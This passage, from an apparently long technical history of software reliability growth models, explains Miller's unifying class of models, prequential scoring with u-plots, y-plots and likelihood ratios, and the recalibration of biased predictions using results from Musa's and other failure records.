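At 50 hours the curves differ by about two failures, while chance alone would typically move the count by about six. The exact failure times hardly help distinguish the curves, because if the Goel–Okumoto curve were correct, the times of the 50 failures would typically be only about 1.3 times as likely under it as under the Musa–Okumoto curve.

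But the forecasts for the next 100 hours range from 10 failures to 21. By 1,000 hours, the Goel–Okumoto model predicts almost no further failures, while the Musa–Okumoto model still predicts about one a day. The two models could lead a manager to quite different decisions about whether to release the program after 100 hours of testing, and the record offers almost no basis for choosing between them.

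### Miller's single class

The statistician Douglas Miller showed how closely these models are related. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, began with a program whose faults have any rates at all, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Each fault causes its first failure after an exponentially distributed time, independently of the others, and programmers then remove it perfectly. An order statistic is a value's place in a sorted list, and the failure record is simply a sorted list of these times, hence the name. By time t, fault i has shown itself with probability 1 − e^(−λᵢt). Adding up over the faults gives the expected number of failures, and the slope of that sum is the failure rate:

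m(t) = Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢt).

If all the λᵢ are equal, this is the Jelinski–Moranda model. If they form a geometric sequence, each a fixed fraction of the one before, they match the pattern in Nagel and Skrivan's programs. The rates can also be random. When they follow a gamma distribution, or an extension of it that allows an infinite number of very small faults, the expected failure rate has the form

m(t) = c / (β + t)^(α+1),

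and the value of α determines the model:

| Value of α | Model | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to infinity, with α/β fixed | Jelinski–Moranda or Goel–Okumoto | Finite |
| Above 0 | Littlewood | Finite |
| 0 | Musa–Okumoto | Unlimited |
| Between −1 and 0, with β = 0 | Power law | Unlimited |

The first row follows because a gamma distribution with a very large α has almost no spread, which makes the faults equal. With α/β fixed at η, the failure rate is proportional to (1 + ηt/α)^(−(α+1)), which tends to e^(−ηt) as α grows. The power law comes from turning Duane's straight line into a Poisson process, a step usually credited to L. H. Crow. Its failure rate is abt^(b−1), where b is one minus the slope of Duane's line. The power law also corresponds to a pattern that R. W. Phillips found in IBM software, where the number of faults of each size was proportional to an inverse power of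 the size.

Since α can vary continuously, there is no sharp boundary between models with finite and infinite totals. Miller pointed out that even if Littlewood's model were true with α close to zero, the Musa–Okumoto model might well fit the data better. He suggested treating the whole table as a single model and calling it the J-M-G-O-L-M-O-D-C model, after its inventors.

The Littlewood–Verrall model is not in Miller's class, because it treats successive inter-failure times as independent. Miller showed that these times cannot be independent for a program in his class with three or more faults of unequal size. In the second NASA study, neighbouring times were mostly positively correlated, with a few correlations above 0.5. However, unlike Miller's class, Littlewood–Verrall allows for bad fixes.

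All failure rates in the class are completely monotone. This means that the rate is positive, that it falls more and more slowly, and that its higher derivatives keep alternating in sign. Each term λe^(−λt) has this property, so any sum of them does too. A smoothly falling curve can still fail this condition. For example, 1/(t² + 2t + 2) falls smoothly to zero, but its fourth derivative has the wrong sign near t = 0, so no set of independent faults could produce it.

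Miller also proved a converse, that virtually any completely monotone curve is the failure rate of some possible set of faults. The assumptions about random use and perfect fixes therefore imply only that the curve is completely monotone. Its shape depends on the sizes of the faults, which nobody knows in advance. In the NASA experiments, programs by different people seemed to share a geometric pattern, but with distinctly different parameters.

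In 1985 Miller still thought that the gamma family might be rich enough for most purposes. But in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, Miller (1991) stated that prediction from any single parametric family (a set of curves that share one formula and differ only in a few constants) "cannot be justified". Such predictions may still be accurate, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one family's curve over the many others that are equally possible.

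Sofer and Miller instead dropped the formula and fitted the completely monotone curve closest to the data. The general theory only loosely constrains extrapolations from this curve. If an analyst requires only that the failure rate fall, and fall ever more slowly, forecasts can range from the rate staying at its present level forever to it continuing down in a straight line until it reaches zero. Requirements on the higher derivatives narrow the range, but a forecast far into the future still needs a further assumption.

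### The 1983 comparison

By the early 1980s engineers had many models but no agreed way to choose among them. Keiller, Littlewood, Miller and Sofer argued in 1983 that users care only about the quality of the predictions, and compared several models and estimation methods on real failure records. Some predictions were extremely poor, notably those from the Jelinski–Moranda model with maximum likelihood estimates, while others seemed quite good. Each result applied to the combination of model and estimation method, rather than to the model alone.

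Earlier comparisons had mostly been arguments about assumptions. Such arguments could discredit the assumption that all faults are the same size, but every model left something out. Littlewood's allowed for faults of different sizes but assumed that fixes were perfect, and all the models assumed that use stays the same and left out interactions between faults. Nobody could tell from first principles which omission would harm a forecast most. Realistic assumptions don't guarantee a good forecast either. The second NASA study tried a forecast based on a rough version of a model from the first study, which had seemed to describe the data fairly well. The forecast fell within the 95% confidence interval for the observed failure rate only 53% of the time.

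The other traditional test was how well a model fitted past data. According to Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models*, papers in the 1970s invariably proposed a new model and then checked its fit on a small dataset. Abdel-Ghaly says the standard tests of fit are of little use here for two reasons. Even the simplest growth models are too complicated for them, and the usual theory of maximum likelihood describes what happens as data accumulate without limit, so it fails for a model in which the number of faults limits the number of failures.

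No test of fit can distinguish between some pairs of models, even in principle. The Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models differ only in whether the initial number of faults is fixed or a Poisson random number. Telling them apart would require records from many programs written under the same conditions, but a failure record comes from only one program. Miller showed that, given the number of failures so far, the failure times have exactly the same distribution under both models. The estimates can still differ because the two likelihood functions differ. That is why the Jelinski–Moranda forecast in the earlier example with five failures was more than three times as long as the one from Musa's curve.

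## Scoring models on their own past predictions, 1982 to 1986

If neither a model's assumptions nor its fit to old data shows how well it predicts, an analyst can test its predictions on an old failure record. The analyst hides everything after, say, the 35th failure, uses the model to predict when the 36th will occur, then adds the actual time to the data and predicts the 37th, and so on to the end of the record. Scoring the predictions is difficult because each one is a probability distribution, but the analyst observes only a single number and never learns the true distribution.

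### The prequential principle

Weather forecasters face the same difficulty every day, and the statistician Philip Dawid used them as his main example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Anyone can check this from the forecasts and the weather, without knowing the "true" probability of rain on a particular day. Dawid doubted that such a probability had much practical meaning.

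Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A stricter test is to also check calibration on subsets of days, selected using only what the forecaster knew beforehand. If wet days tend to come in runs, the constant forecast fails this test on days that follow rain, because it rains on more than 30% of them.

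Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) set out a general approach to statistics based on such forecasts. He called it "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential", as he explains in a later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*. The forecaster predicts each event before observing it, so no observation helps to produce its own forecast. This avoids the overly favorable results that come from testing a method on the data used to fit it.

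The prequential principle is that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts actually issued and on what then happened. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), point out that two forecasters with different models can issue identical forecasts for everything that happened. Their forecasts would have differed only if events had gone another way, so the record gives no reason to prefer either forecaster. Growth models can therefore be compared by which led to better predictions, without deciding whether the Jelinski–Moranda or the Goel–Okumoto model is true, which no single failure record can show.

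### Why the score belongs to the whole prediction system

In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) applied this way of judging to software. They gave users tools for choosing among predictions for their own program, rather than trying to find the model that is best in general. They called the result a partial solution.

The tools score prediction systems, because a prediction depends on the estimation method and the prediction rule as well as on the model. For *Software reliability prediction*, another thesis supervised by Littlewood, Chan (1986) wrote new programs to find maximum likelihood estimates and compared them with the programs Abdel-Ghaly had used. For some records, the older programs had stopped too early, at values that were not the maximum. This estimation error would make a model's predictions worse.

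A model can still predict well when its estimates are strange. When Chan fitted Littlewood's model of unequal faults to System 1, the estimate of N was 698,491 after 91 failures and 108 after 92. After 103 failures it was ten million, the highest value the program allowed. But a small number of large faults can imply nearly the same near-term failure rate as a huge number of tiny ones, and in Abdel-Ghaly's comparison this model predicted System 1 better than any other.

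### The u-plot

Suppose a program runs for 20, 40, 60, 30 and 50 hours between failures, and two prediction systems forecast each time. System A always predicts an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 hours, and System B one with a mean of 50 hours. Real systems revise their predictions after every failure, but the scoring works the same way.

To make a u-plot, the analyst first evaluates each predicted cumulative distribution at the observed time. The result, u, is the predicted probability of a failure at or before that time. For A's prediction of the first failure, u is 1 − e^(−20/100), or 0.18.

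| Observed time | u for A | u for B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 40 hours | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 60 hours | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 30 hours | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 50 hours | 0.39 | 0.63 |

If the predicted distributions are right, the u-values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For instance, a tenth of them should fall below 0.1, because events with a predicted probability of 10% should happen a tenth of the time. This holds even if every prediction has a different distribution, so the method suits a program that keeps changing.

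The analyst then marks the u-values on a horizontal axis from 0 to 1 and draws a staircase that rises by 1/n at each of the n values. If the u-values are uniform, the staircase stays close to the diagonal. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest vertical gap between the staircase and the diagonal.

All of A's u-values are below 0.5, which would happen only one time in 32 if A were right. Its staircase reaches 1 at u = 0.45, where the diagonal is only at 0.45, so the Kolmogorov distance is 0.55. Small u-values mean that failures came sooner than predicted, so a curve above the diagonal indicates optimistic predictions and a curve below it indicates pessimistic ones.

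B's distance is 0.33. Its u-values lie on both sides of 0.5, but they are all between 0.33 and 0.70. The five times vary less than exponential times usually do, so B's distribution is about right on average but too spread out. A u-plot can also show this kind of error, given enough predictions.

Statistical tables give the distance that uniform values would exceed only 5% of the time. For five values it is 0.56, so even A just passes. These tables are only approximate for growth models, because a prediction system works from estimates and its u-values would not be perfectly uniform even if its model were true. Successive predictions also share most of their data, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next. Dawid and Vovk add that a significance level can depend on a forecaster's entire model, including forecasts it never had to issue, although for many useful tests this dependence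 fades as the number of forecasts grows. A result beyond the 1% limit is still good evidence against a prediction system, but the difference between 4% and 6% means little.

### The y-plot

The u-plot ignores the order of the predictions. Suppose that ten u-values are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, in that order. The u-plot looks almost perfect, with a distance of 0.05 from the diagonal. But the predictions were too optimistic for the first five failures, which all came before their predicted medians, and too pessimistic for the last five, which all came after them. These errors cancel out in the plot.

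The y-plot keeps the values in order. Each u is first converted to

x = −log(1 − u).

For an exponential prediction, x is the observed time divided by the predicted mean. If predictions of any form are right, the x-values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Their running total should therefore climb steadily, reaching about half its final value halfway through the predictions. Dividing each running total by the final one gives the y-values. The last y is always 1, and the others should look uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the analyst draws the same kind of staircase and measures its distance from the diagonal.

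In the example with ten values, the first five predictions contribute only 16% of the total. The y-plot has a distance of 0.43, which is close to the 5% limit for nine values.

The y-plot also misses some errors, because it detects only whether a system's error changes over time. For A the x-values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, and for B they are twice as large. Dividing by the total removes this difference, so both systems have y-values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.75 and 1. A was too optimistic throughout, but the y-plot doesn't show this because the error stayed the same.

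### The prequential likelihood ratio

To compare two systems directly, an analyst looks up the probability density that each one gave to the time that actually occurred. For the first failure, A's density at 20 hours is e^(−0.2)/100, or 0.0082, and B's is e^(−0.4)/50, or 0.0134. The ratio of A to B is 0.61. The analyst repeats this for every failure and multiplies the ratios:

0.61 × 0.75 × 0.91 × 0.67 × 0.82 = 0.23.

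A system's prequential likelihood is the product of its densities, and the prequential likelihood ratio of A to B is 0.23. The likelihoods mean little on their own, since measuring time in minutes would change both of them but not their ratio. The ratio favours B by a little over 4 to 1. That isn't much, and a sixth run of 216 hours would bring the two systems level again.

Dawid and Vovk describe such a ratio as a gambler's winnings. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from A's distributions, and a gambler who believes B starts with £1. The gambler stakes everything on the time of each failure in turn, dividing the money among the possible times according to B's distributions. After five failures the gambler has £4.33. If A's distributions were right, the chance of the gambler ever multiplying the initial £1 by k would be at most 1 in k. A likelihood ratio can therefore be interpreted without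 a table, and a ratio that grows without limit discredits A.

According to Abdel-Ghaly, the ratio can reveal predictions that are too noisy as well as those that are consistently wrong in one direction. Suppose that a program's true mean time to failure stays at 100 hours, while a system alternately predicts means of 50 and 200 hours. The errors largely cancel in a u-plot, where the distance would settle at about 0.06, too small to notice in a record of ordinary length. They don't form a trend, so the y-plot doesn't reveal them either. But the observed times often fall where the predicted density is too low, and after 20 predictions the ratio would typically be about 150 to 1 in favor of the true distribution. The opposite error, a smooth series of predictions for a program whose reliability actually fluctuates, also lowers the likelihood.

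Miller devised a simple predictor to show why the plots are not enough. It uses no growth model, but averages the last two inter-failure times and predicts an exponential distribution with that mean. Those two times are a fair but very small sample of the program's current reliability, so the predictions are roughly unbiased but extremely erratic. When Abdel-Ghaly applied it to System 1, its distances were 0.078 on the u-plot and 0.069 on the y-plot, both better than those of the Jelinski–Moranda and Littlewood–Verrall systems. The likelihood ratio, however, favoured both systems over Miller's predictor, Jelinski–Moranda by about six million to one and Littlewood–Verrall by more than a billion to one.

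Under this ratio, a prediction system is disqualified if it wrongly predicts that a program has no faults left. When the program then fails, the predicted density for that failure is zero, and the system's prequential likelihood stays at zero from then on. This happened in Abdel-Ghaly's study to a model based on the Weibull distribution, which repeatedly predicted that two of Musa's software systems were free of faults. A user who had acted on such a prediction might think the disqualification fair, though it seems harsh for a single error.

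A likelihood ratio can show which of two systems predicts better, but not whether that system predicts well or what kind of mistakes it makes, so an analyst also needs the plots.

### Results for System 1

Abdel-Ghaly compared ten prediction systems on System 1. Each started from the first 35 inter-failure times and predicted the other 101 one by one. The main results for three of the ten were:

| | Jelinski–Moranda | Littlewood–Verrall | Littlewood |
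|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on the u-plot | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.081 |
| Distance on the y-plot | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.064 |
| Average change in the predicted median from one failure to the next | about 10% | about 3% | about 4% |
| Likelihood ratio, Littlewood to this system | about 7,250 | about 33 | 1 |

The Jelinski–Moranda u-plot lies above the diagonal everywhere, and its distance from the diagonal is significant at the 1% level, so the model's predictions were too optimistic. The Littlewood–Verrall plot lies almost entirely below the diagonal, and its distance is significant at the 5% level, so that model's predictions were too pessimistic. The Littlewood plot stays very close to the diagonal, and its distance is not statistically significant.

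These findings are useful even to someone who has only the two biased systems. Abdel-Ghaly inferred that the truth probably lay between their predictions, somewhat closer to Littlewood–Verrall's, and that a cautious user could rely on Littlewood–Verrall for the next prediction with little risk of overestimating the program's reliability. A consistent bias may also be correctable, and Littlewood and his colleagues had already begun trying to correct it.

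None of the y-plot distances in the table reaches the 10% limit, but the Jelinski–Moranda plot changes slope at about the 90th failure. Up to then, 24 of 55 u-values were above 0.5, which is close to half. After that only 10 of 46 were, so most of the optimism came late. This may be because the model's estimates of N were always only a little higher than the number of faults already found: 55 after 40 failures, 99 after 80 and 133 after 120. The model therefore kept predicting that few faults remained, which it should do if the faults are of unequal size, as the NASA experiments found.

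The likelihood ratio can also change a good deal along the way. This table follows the ratio of Jelinski–Moranda to Littlewood–Verrall, so a figure above 1 favours Jelinski–Moranda:

| Up to failure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 45 | 1.19 |
| 55 | 0.32 |
| 65 | 0.25 |
| 75 | 0.096 |
| 85 | 0.75 |
| 95 | 6.5 |
| 105 | 0.088 |
| 115 | 0.0018 |
| 125 | 0.0008 |
| 135 | 0.0012 |

The two systems scored about equally over the first 60 predictions. Littlewood–Verrall then moved ahead, and by the 125th failure it led by about 1,200 to 1. By the end its lead had fallen to about 220 to 1, after a final run of 4,116 seconds that better fit the predictions of the other, more optimistic system.

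The u-plot and the likelihood ratio can rank models differently. Abdel-Ghaly repeated the analysis with System 1 as a series of failure counts, using versions of the models designed for counts. Littlewood–Verrall now had the better u-plot, with a distance of 0.10 compared with 0.23 for the Littlewood model, but the likelihood ratio still favoured the Littlewood model by about 70 to 1. Jelinski–Moranda did badly on both measures, with a u-plot distance of 0.45. When the two measures conflict, the likelihood ratio should carry more weight in choosing a prediction system, because it reflects every kind of error and the u-plot reflects only some. The u-plot is also less suited to counts, because it needs an approximation to turn whole numbers into a continuous scale.

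### Different programs, different winners

The thesis covers 18 records of failure times and 11 of failure counts. The table gives the results for six of the failure-time records, and its last column compares the same two systems on each. The "Bayesian" systems average over some of the unknown parameters, as Littlewood and Sofer did for the Jelinski–Moranda model. The "Poisson" version of Littlewood's model treats the number of faults as random.

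| Record | Predictions | Highest prequential likelihood | Littlewood–Verrall against Jelinski–Moranda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musa's System 1 | 101 | Littlewood, with its Poisson version almost equal | ahead, 220 to 1 |
| B10 | 56 | Littlewood | ahead, 2 to 1 |
| British Aerospace | 127 | Bayesian Littlewood | behind, 2 to 1 |
| Musa's System 14C | 16 | Bayesian Jelinski–Moranda and Bayesian Littlewood, equal | behind, 39 to 1 |
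| Musa's System 17 | 25 | Bayesian Jelinski–Moranda | ahead, 5 to 1 |
| Musa's System 2 | 41 | Poisson version of Littlewood | ahead, 170 to 1 |

Jelinski–Moranda predicted poorly on System 1 but did well on the British Aerospace record, which contains 207 inter-failure times from a system with faults in its hardware design as well as its software. The model's u-plot distance was only 0.083. Its estimate of N was 257 after both 80 and 206 failures, although it ranged from 183 to 359 in between. Nearly all the prediction systems did well on this record, and Abdel-Ghaly found it hard to recommend one over the rest.

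On System 14C, Littlewood–Verrall was again far too pessimistic or too optimistic, with a u-plot distance of 0.44, the largest across all ten systems. However, the record is short, and Jelinski–Moranda's good score there is partly accidental. For most of its predictions, the data did not meet Littlewood and Verrall's condition for a finite N, so the model predicted no growth.

Some of these differences are too small to matter. On B10, the Littlewood model did better than Littlewood–Verrall by a ratio of only 1.2. Littlewood–Verrall was consistently pessimistic, while the Littlewood predictions were closer on average but fluctuated more. The larger differences favor opposite models on different programs. No one could have picked the right system for all six records in advance. Chan argued that software engineering was not understood well enough to identify the best model from a program's characteristics.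 He recommended running many systems at once and choosing by their past accuracy on the program in question.

### From past accuracy to the next prediction

That recommendation also depends on the assumption that the system with the best record so far will make the best next prediction. The prequential principle is a rule for judging forecasts already made, so it doesn't guarantee this.

The ratios for System 1 allow a small test of choosing a model by its past accuracy. Suppose that at the 45th failure, and every ten failures after that, a user picked whichever of the two models was ahead and relied on it for the next ten. Four of the nine choices would have been right. The worst choice came at the 95th failure, when Jelinski–Moranda was ahead by 6.5 to 1 but Littlewood–Verrall did better over the next ten failures by more than 70 to 1. Overall, the likelihood of the observed failures under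 the user's predictions would have been about 280 times lower than under Littlewood–Verrall alone, though still higher than under Jelinski–Moranda alone.

This comparison covers only one record and two biased systems, and a user with all ten would have had better options. Three of the five misleading leads were smaller than 7 to 1. The other two were Littlewood–Verrall's. Its tenfold lead at the 75th failure disappeared within 20 more failures, but its lead of about 1,200 to 1 at the 125th shrank only to about 840 to 1 over the next ten. Still, a lead of five or ten to one after a few dozen failures seems too small to rely on heavily.

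Combining several prediction systems is safer than choosing one. An analyst can average their predicted distributions, weighting each in proportion to its system's prequential likelihood so far. If the weights start out equal, the prequential likelihood of the combined forecast is the plain average of the separate ones, so it can never fall behind the best by more than a factor of 2 with two systems, or a factor of 10 with ten. On the System 1 data, the average of Jelinski–Moranda and Littlewood–Verrall would have finished behind Littlewood–Verrall by a factor of 2, whereas Jelinski–Moranda alone finished behind by a factor of 280.

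Automatic selection did better in a later and larger trial. Brocklehurst (1995), in *Software Reliability Prediction*, analysed seven failure records with a wider range of systems, including some with corrected predictions, and a procedure that picked among them by past accuracy. The selected predictions were probably about as accurate as those of any single system. That is a good result for a user who doesn't know in advance which system will be best, although it also means that the procedure was little better than the best system alone.

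All of these scores are for predictions of the next failure. An analyst can use the same method to score the longer forecasts that managers need, but has far fewer of them to score. After the first 35 failures, the System 1 data have room for only two non-overlapping forecasts, each made 40 failures ahead.

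## Correcting predictions by their past errors, 1985 to 1996

On System 1, the Jelinski–Moranda model was usually too optimistic and the Littlewood–Verrall model usually too pessimistic. Such predictions can still be useful if the error is steady, because an analyst who knows the error can allow for it. A u-plot measures this kind of error, and Littlewood and Keiller suggested in 1984 that analysts could use the plot to correct the next prediction. Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues set out the developed method, called recalibration, in *Recalibrating software reliability models* (1990) and tested it on simulated and real failures.

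### How recalibration works

Let F̂(t) be the predicted probability that the next failure comes within t hours, and F(t) the true probability. Suppose that a fixed rule G links the two:

F(t) = G(F̂(t)).

If G(0.3) is 0.5, events happen half the time when the prediction system gives them a 30% chance. For a well-calibrated system, G(u) equals u for every u.

The u-plot estimates G. A u-value is the value of F̂ at the time the program actually failed. It is at most 0.3 if the program fails by the time F̂ reaches 0.3, and the true probability of that is G(0.3). The same holds for every other level, so G is the cumulative distribution of the u-values, and the u-plot shows the share of past u-values at or below each level. Strictly, the argument requires G to be the same for every prediction in the plot. In practice, G only has to change slowly enough for past errors to be a fair guide to the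 next one.

The procedure has four stages:

1. Check that the errors in past predictions have stayed roughly constant.
2. Draw the u-plot of the predictions so far and join up its steps into a continuous line. This line is the estimate of G.
3. Make the next prediction with the growth model in the usual way. This is the "raw" prediction.
4. Replace each probability in the raw prediction with the height of the line at that probability.

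After the next failure, the analyst adds its u-value to the plot and starts again. Each correction uses only earlier failures, so the analyst can score the corrected predictions like any others. The correction depends only on the growth model's predictions and their outcomes, not on how the model works. That has made it easy to use elsewhere, for example on failures of self-driving cars.

Predictor A from the earlier example always gave an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 hours, and the program failed after 20, 40, 60, 30 and 50 hours. In order of size, A's u-values are 0.18, 0.26, 0.33, 0.39 and 0.45. The joined-up line starts at zero, reaches heights of 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6 at these points, and ends at 1. (With steps of 1/5, it would reach 1 at the last u-value, and the corrected probability of a run longer than 60 hours would be zero.) The line reaches one half at 0.33,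 and A's distribution reaches 0.33 at 40 hours, so the corrected median is 40 hours instead of 69.

Predictor B, which always gave a mean of 50 hours, needs a much smaller correction:

| | A, raw | A, corrected | B, raw | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to the next failure | 69 hours | 40 hours | 35 hours | 40 hours |
| Chance of running 100 hours without failure | 37% | 11% | 14% | 7% |

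The two predictors started far apart and now nearly agree. Since A never changes its prediction, its corrected median is just the median of the five recorded times, which requires no model to find. Recalibration is more useful when the raw predictions change, because the model then follows the growth in reliability while the u-plot corrects the model's usual error. If A raised its predicted mean to 200 hours after a series of repairs, for example, the same line would give a corrected median of 80 hours.

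Five points are far too few in practice, because the middle of the line would typically be wrong by about 0.2, compared with 0.06 for a line based on 80 u-values.

### A test with deliberately wrong models

Only simulated failure records can show directly whether a correction brought a prediction closer to the truth. Brocklehurst and colleagues generated 100 records of 101 inter-failure times from each of five growth models: Jelinski–Moranda, Duane's power law, Littlewood, Littlewood–Verrall and a close relative of Littlewood–Verrall. They fitted the other four models to each record, so the fitted model was always wrong. They then corrected each of the 2,000 final predictions with a u-plot of the 81 predictions before it.

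Brocklehurst gives the full tables in her 1995 thesis. The "closer" columns show how often the corrected prediction was nearer to the truth than the raw one, first by Kolmogorov distance from the true distribution and then by the median:

| Cases | Share of all cases | Closer to the true distribution | Closer to the true median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 61% | 70% |
| Bias on the u-plot at the 5% level | 43% | 89% | 91% |
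| Bias on the u-plot at the 1% level | 27% | 92% | 94% |

The method works very well when there is a clear bias to remove. In the 57% of cases without significant bias, the figures imply that the corrected distribution was closer only about 40% of the time. The correction does little harm there, because the u-plot lies near the diagonal and changes the prediction very little. The joined-up line is also slightly jagged, which puts it at a disadvantage when distributions are compared by their largest gaps. On medians, where the jaggedness matters less, the correction still helped in a little over half of these cases.

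Earlier corrections did worse. The simulated analyst began predicting at the 20th failure and correcting at the 40th, so the first corrections relied on only 20 u-values. From the 40th failure to the end of the series, recalibration improved most of the predicted distributions in only 38% of cases, but it improved most of the medians in 61%.

Keeping only the cases that passed the y-plot check in the first stage of the procedure should have removed those with changing errors, but it lowered the success rate from 61% to 56%. Brocklehurst concluded that the y-plot gives little indication of whether recalibration will help, and recommended applying the correction routinely.

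### Why fitting the past is not enough

A shorter method is to fit the model once to the whole record instead of refitting it after every failure. The analyst then calculates what the fitted model implies for each earlier failure and makes a u-plot from those values. Littlewood and Keiller had proposed this version too. A single correction needs one fit instead of 82.

The correction failed in the simulation. The corrected distribution was closer to the truth in only 20% of cases, and the corrected median in 44%. Plots drawn with hindsight showed significant bias in 5% of cases, compared with 43% for plots of genuine predictions.

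One of the simulated records shows what went wrong. Brocklehurst generated it from the power law and fitted the Jelinski–Moranda model. The model's genuine predictions were too optimistic nearly throughout, and their u-plot was significant at the 1% level. When she fitted the model to the first 100 times together, it gave a failure rate that was too high for most of the record and too low at the end. These errors cancelled in the plot, which looked almost perfect. The shortcut therefore barely changed the next prediction, although it was about as optimistic as the earlier ones.

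On another record, the shortcut made the prediction less accurate. The model looked too pessimistic in the hindsight plot, so the correction lengthened a prediction that was already too long.

An estimation method sets a model's parameters to balance the errors across the observed data, which do not include the next failure. However well the model fits those data, an analyst has to examine its forecasts to learn how wrong they are.

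### Why the corrected predictions scored badly

In its original form, recalibration usually brought biased predictions closer to the truth but almost always lowered their prequential likelihood. In the simulation, the corrected predictions had the higher likelihood in only 0.2% of cases. In one case, all 62 corrected predictions were closer to the truth than the raw ones, both in distribution and in median, but the likelihood ratio ended at about 250,000 to 1 against them.

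The likelihood depends on the density, which is the slope of the cumulative distribution. Recalibration multiplies the raw density by the slope of the joined-up line, which is erratic because the line is steep where two past u-values happen to lie close together and shallow where there is a gap. Predictor A's line has a slope of 2.9 just before its last u-value and 0.3 just after it. Its corrected density therefore drops by about 90% at 60 hours, only because 60 hours was the longest of five recorded times. In the case with 62 predictions, the slopes at the observed times ranged from 0.13 to 6.3.

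More data won't fix this, because each new u-value also adds a segment to the line. Even if the raw predictions were perfect, correcting them with the joined-up line would typically reduce the likelihood by about a third at each prediction, however many earlier predictions went into it. Over 62 predictions, the total likelihood would be billions of times lower than without the correction.

A user who only wants a median or the chance of surviving 100 hours can ignore the problem, since those depend on the height of the line and not its slope. But the likelihood ratio, the best general tool for comparing prediction systems, depends on the slope, so it could not be used to decide whether a correction had helped.

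Chan and Littlewood solved the problem in 1986 by smoothing the line with a cubic spline, a curve made of cubic polynomials that join without a kink. They fitted the spline as closely as possible to the u-plot. Smoothing hardly changes the line's height, so the predicted probabilities stay almost the same, but its slope no longer jumps. It takes little extra computing compared with fitting most growth models. On real failure records, the smoothed corrections often improved the u-plot and greatly raised the prequential likelihood.

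### Results on real failures

On System 1, recalibration reduced one model's u-plot distance from 0.205 to 0.119 and another's from 0.150 to 0.089. For about 100 predictions, a distance above roughly 0.135 is significant at the 5% level, so the test detected bias in both models before recalibration but not after.

Another of Musa's records, SS3, supports the method more strongly. Brocklehurst and colleagues used nine models to make 173 predictions each. All nine were wrong, but seven of them largely agreed, which a user might easily have taken as a sign that they were right. Choosing the best model, as Chan had recommended, would not have been enough. Recalibration cut the distance from 0.272 to 0.098 for one model and from 0.238 to 0.086 for another. The 5% limit for 173 predictions is about 0.103, so both passed, the first only narrowly.

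In her thesis, Brocklehurst tried the smoothed method with 16 models on seven records. Eight of the models were conventional growth models, and the others were versions of three simpler methods that do not assume a formula for the failure rate. Two records came from systems she could not describe for confidentiality reasons. The other five came from a single-user workstation at City University. The user recorded its failures for four years, and exposure was the time the user spent at the machine. Most of the faults went unrepaired, so Brocklehurst kept only the first failure from each, to imitate a program whose faults are fixed at once. Many of these failures were features that worked as specified but gave the user difficulty.

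The table shows how many of the 112 combinations of model and record had a significantly biased u-plot:

| | Raw | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| At the 5% level | 80% | 32% |
| At the 1% level | 73% | 16% |

Even where significant bias remained after recalibration, it was much smaller. On one of the workstation records, recalibration removed significant bias from all 16 models. It usually improved the likelihood ratio as well, but often made predictions slightly worse if they had no significant bias to begin with.

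These seven records cover only three systems, because the five from the workstation are one user's complete record and four subsets of it. Still, the raw models failed on the records in different ways, and the same correction helped with most of these failures.

Recalibration also reduced the need for a sophisticated model. The crudest of the simple methods estimates the time to the next failure from a weighted average of recent inter-failure times, with the most weight on the latest. The average covers the longest run of recent times that shows no reliability growth. This method's raw predictions were often about as accurate as those of the more elaborate simple methods, which took far more computing. After recalibration, the best simple methods matched the best conventional models on some records and were slightly less accurate on others, probably because the simple methods' predictions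 fluctuated more.

Recalibration cannot remove this kind of noise. If a system's predictions alternate between much too long and much too short, the correction adjusts them all in the same way, so they still alternate afterwards. It also cannot correct a model that wrongly predicts that no faults remain. Such a model assigns a probability of zero to failure within any finite time, and the correction leaves that zero unchanged.

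### When the error changes

The bias that remained after recalibration came mostly from models whose errors had changed over time. Typically, a model's predictions were accurate early in the record and optimistic later. The u-plot combined both, so the correction was too small. This happened most often with the Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models, which remained biased at the 1% level on four of the seven records.

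One of the confidential records was especially hard to predict. Its 394 failures came in clusters, and during one late cluster, from about the 320th to the 380th failure, the failure rate was around four times as high as just before and after. Many of the models were still badly biased on this record after recalibration.

One remedy is to discard old errors. Brocklehurst also recalibrated with moving windows, using only the most recent 20, 30, 40 or 50 predictions in the u-plot. With windows of 20 or 30, no significant bias remained for any model on any of the seven records.

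A line drawn from a window of 20 u-values is a rough estimate, and it changes noticeably each time a new value replaces an old one. The corrected predictions became noisier as the window got shorter. Windows generally lowered the likelihood where ordinary recalibration had already removed the bias, and gave only a slight gain where some bias remained. Brocklehurst thought windows were worth using only if every prediction system was still biased after ordinary recalibration, or if the only unbiased ones were too noisy.

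Her colleague David Wright faced the same choice with failure counts. He gave older u-values gradually less weight instead of cutting them off at a fixed point. If the weights fell too quickly, his predictions became too noisy as well.

Ideally, the window would begin at the last real change in the error. That point is hard to find, because the y-plot often misses such changes and a change is hard to recognise until many more failures have occurred. The assumption that errors change slowly is therefore hard to check when it matters, although the scores will eventually show if it was wrong.

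### Combining several models

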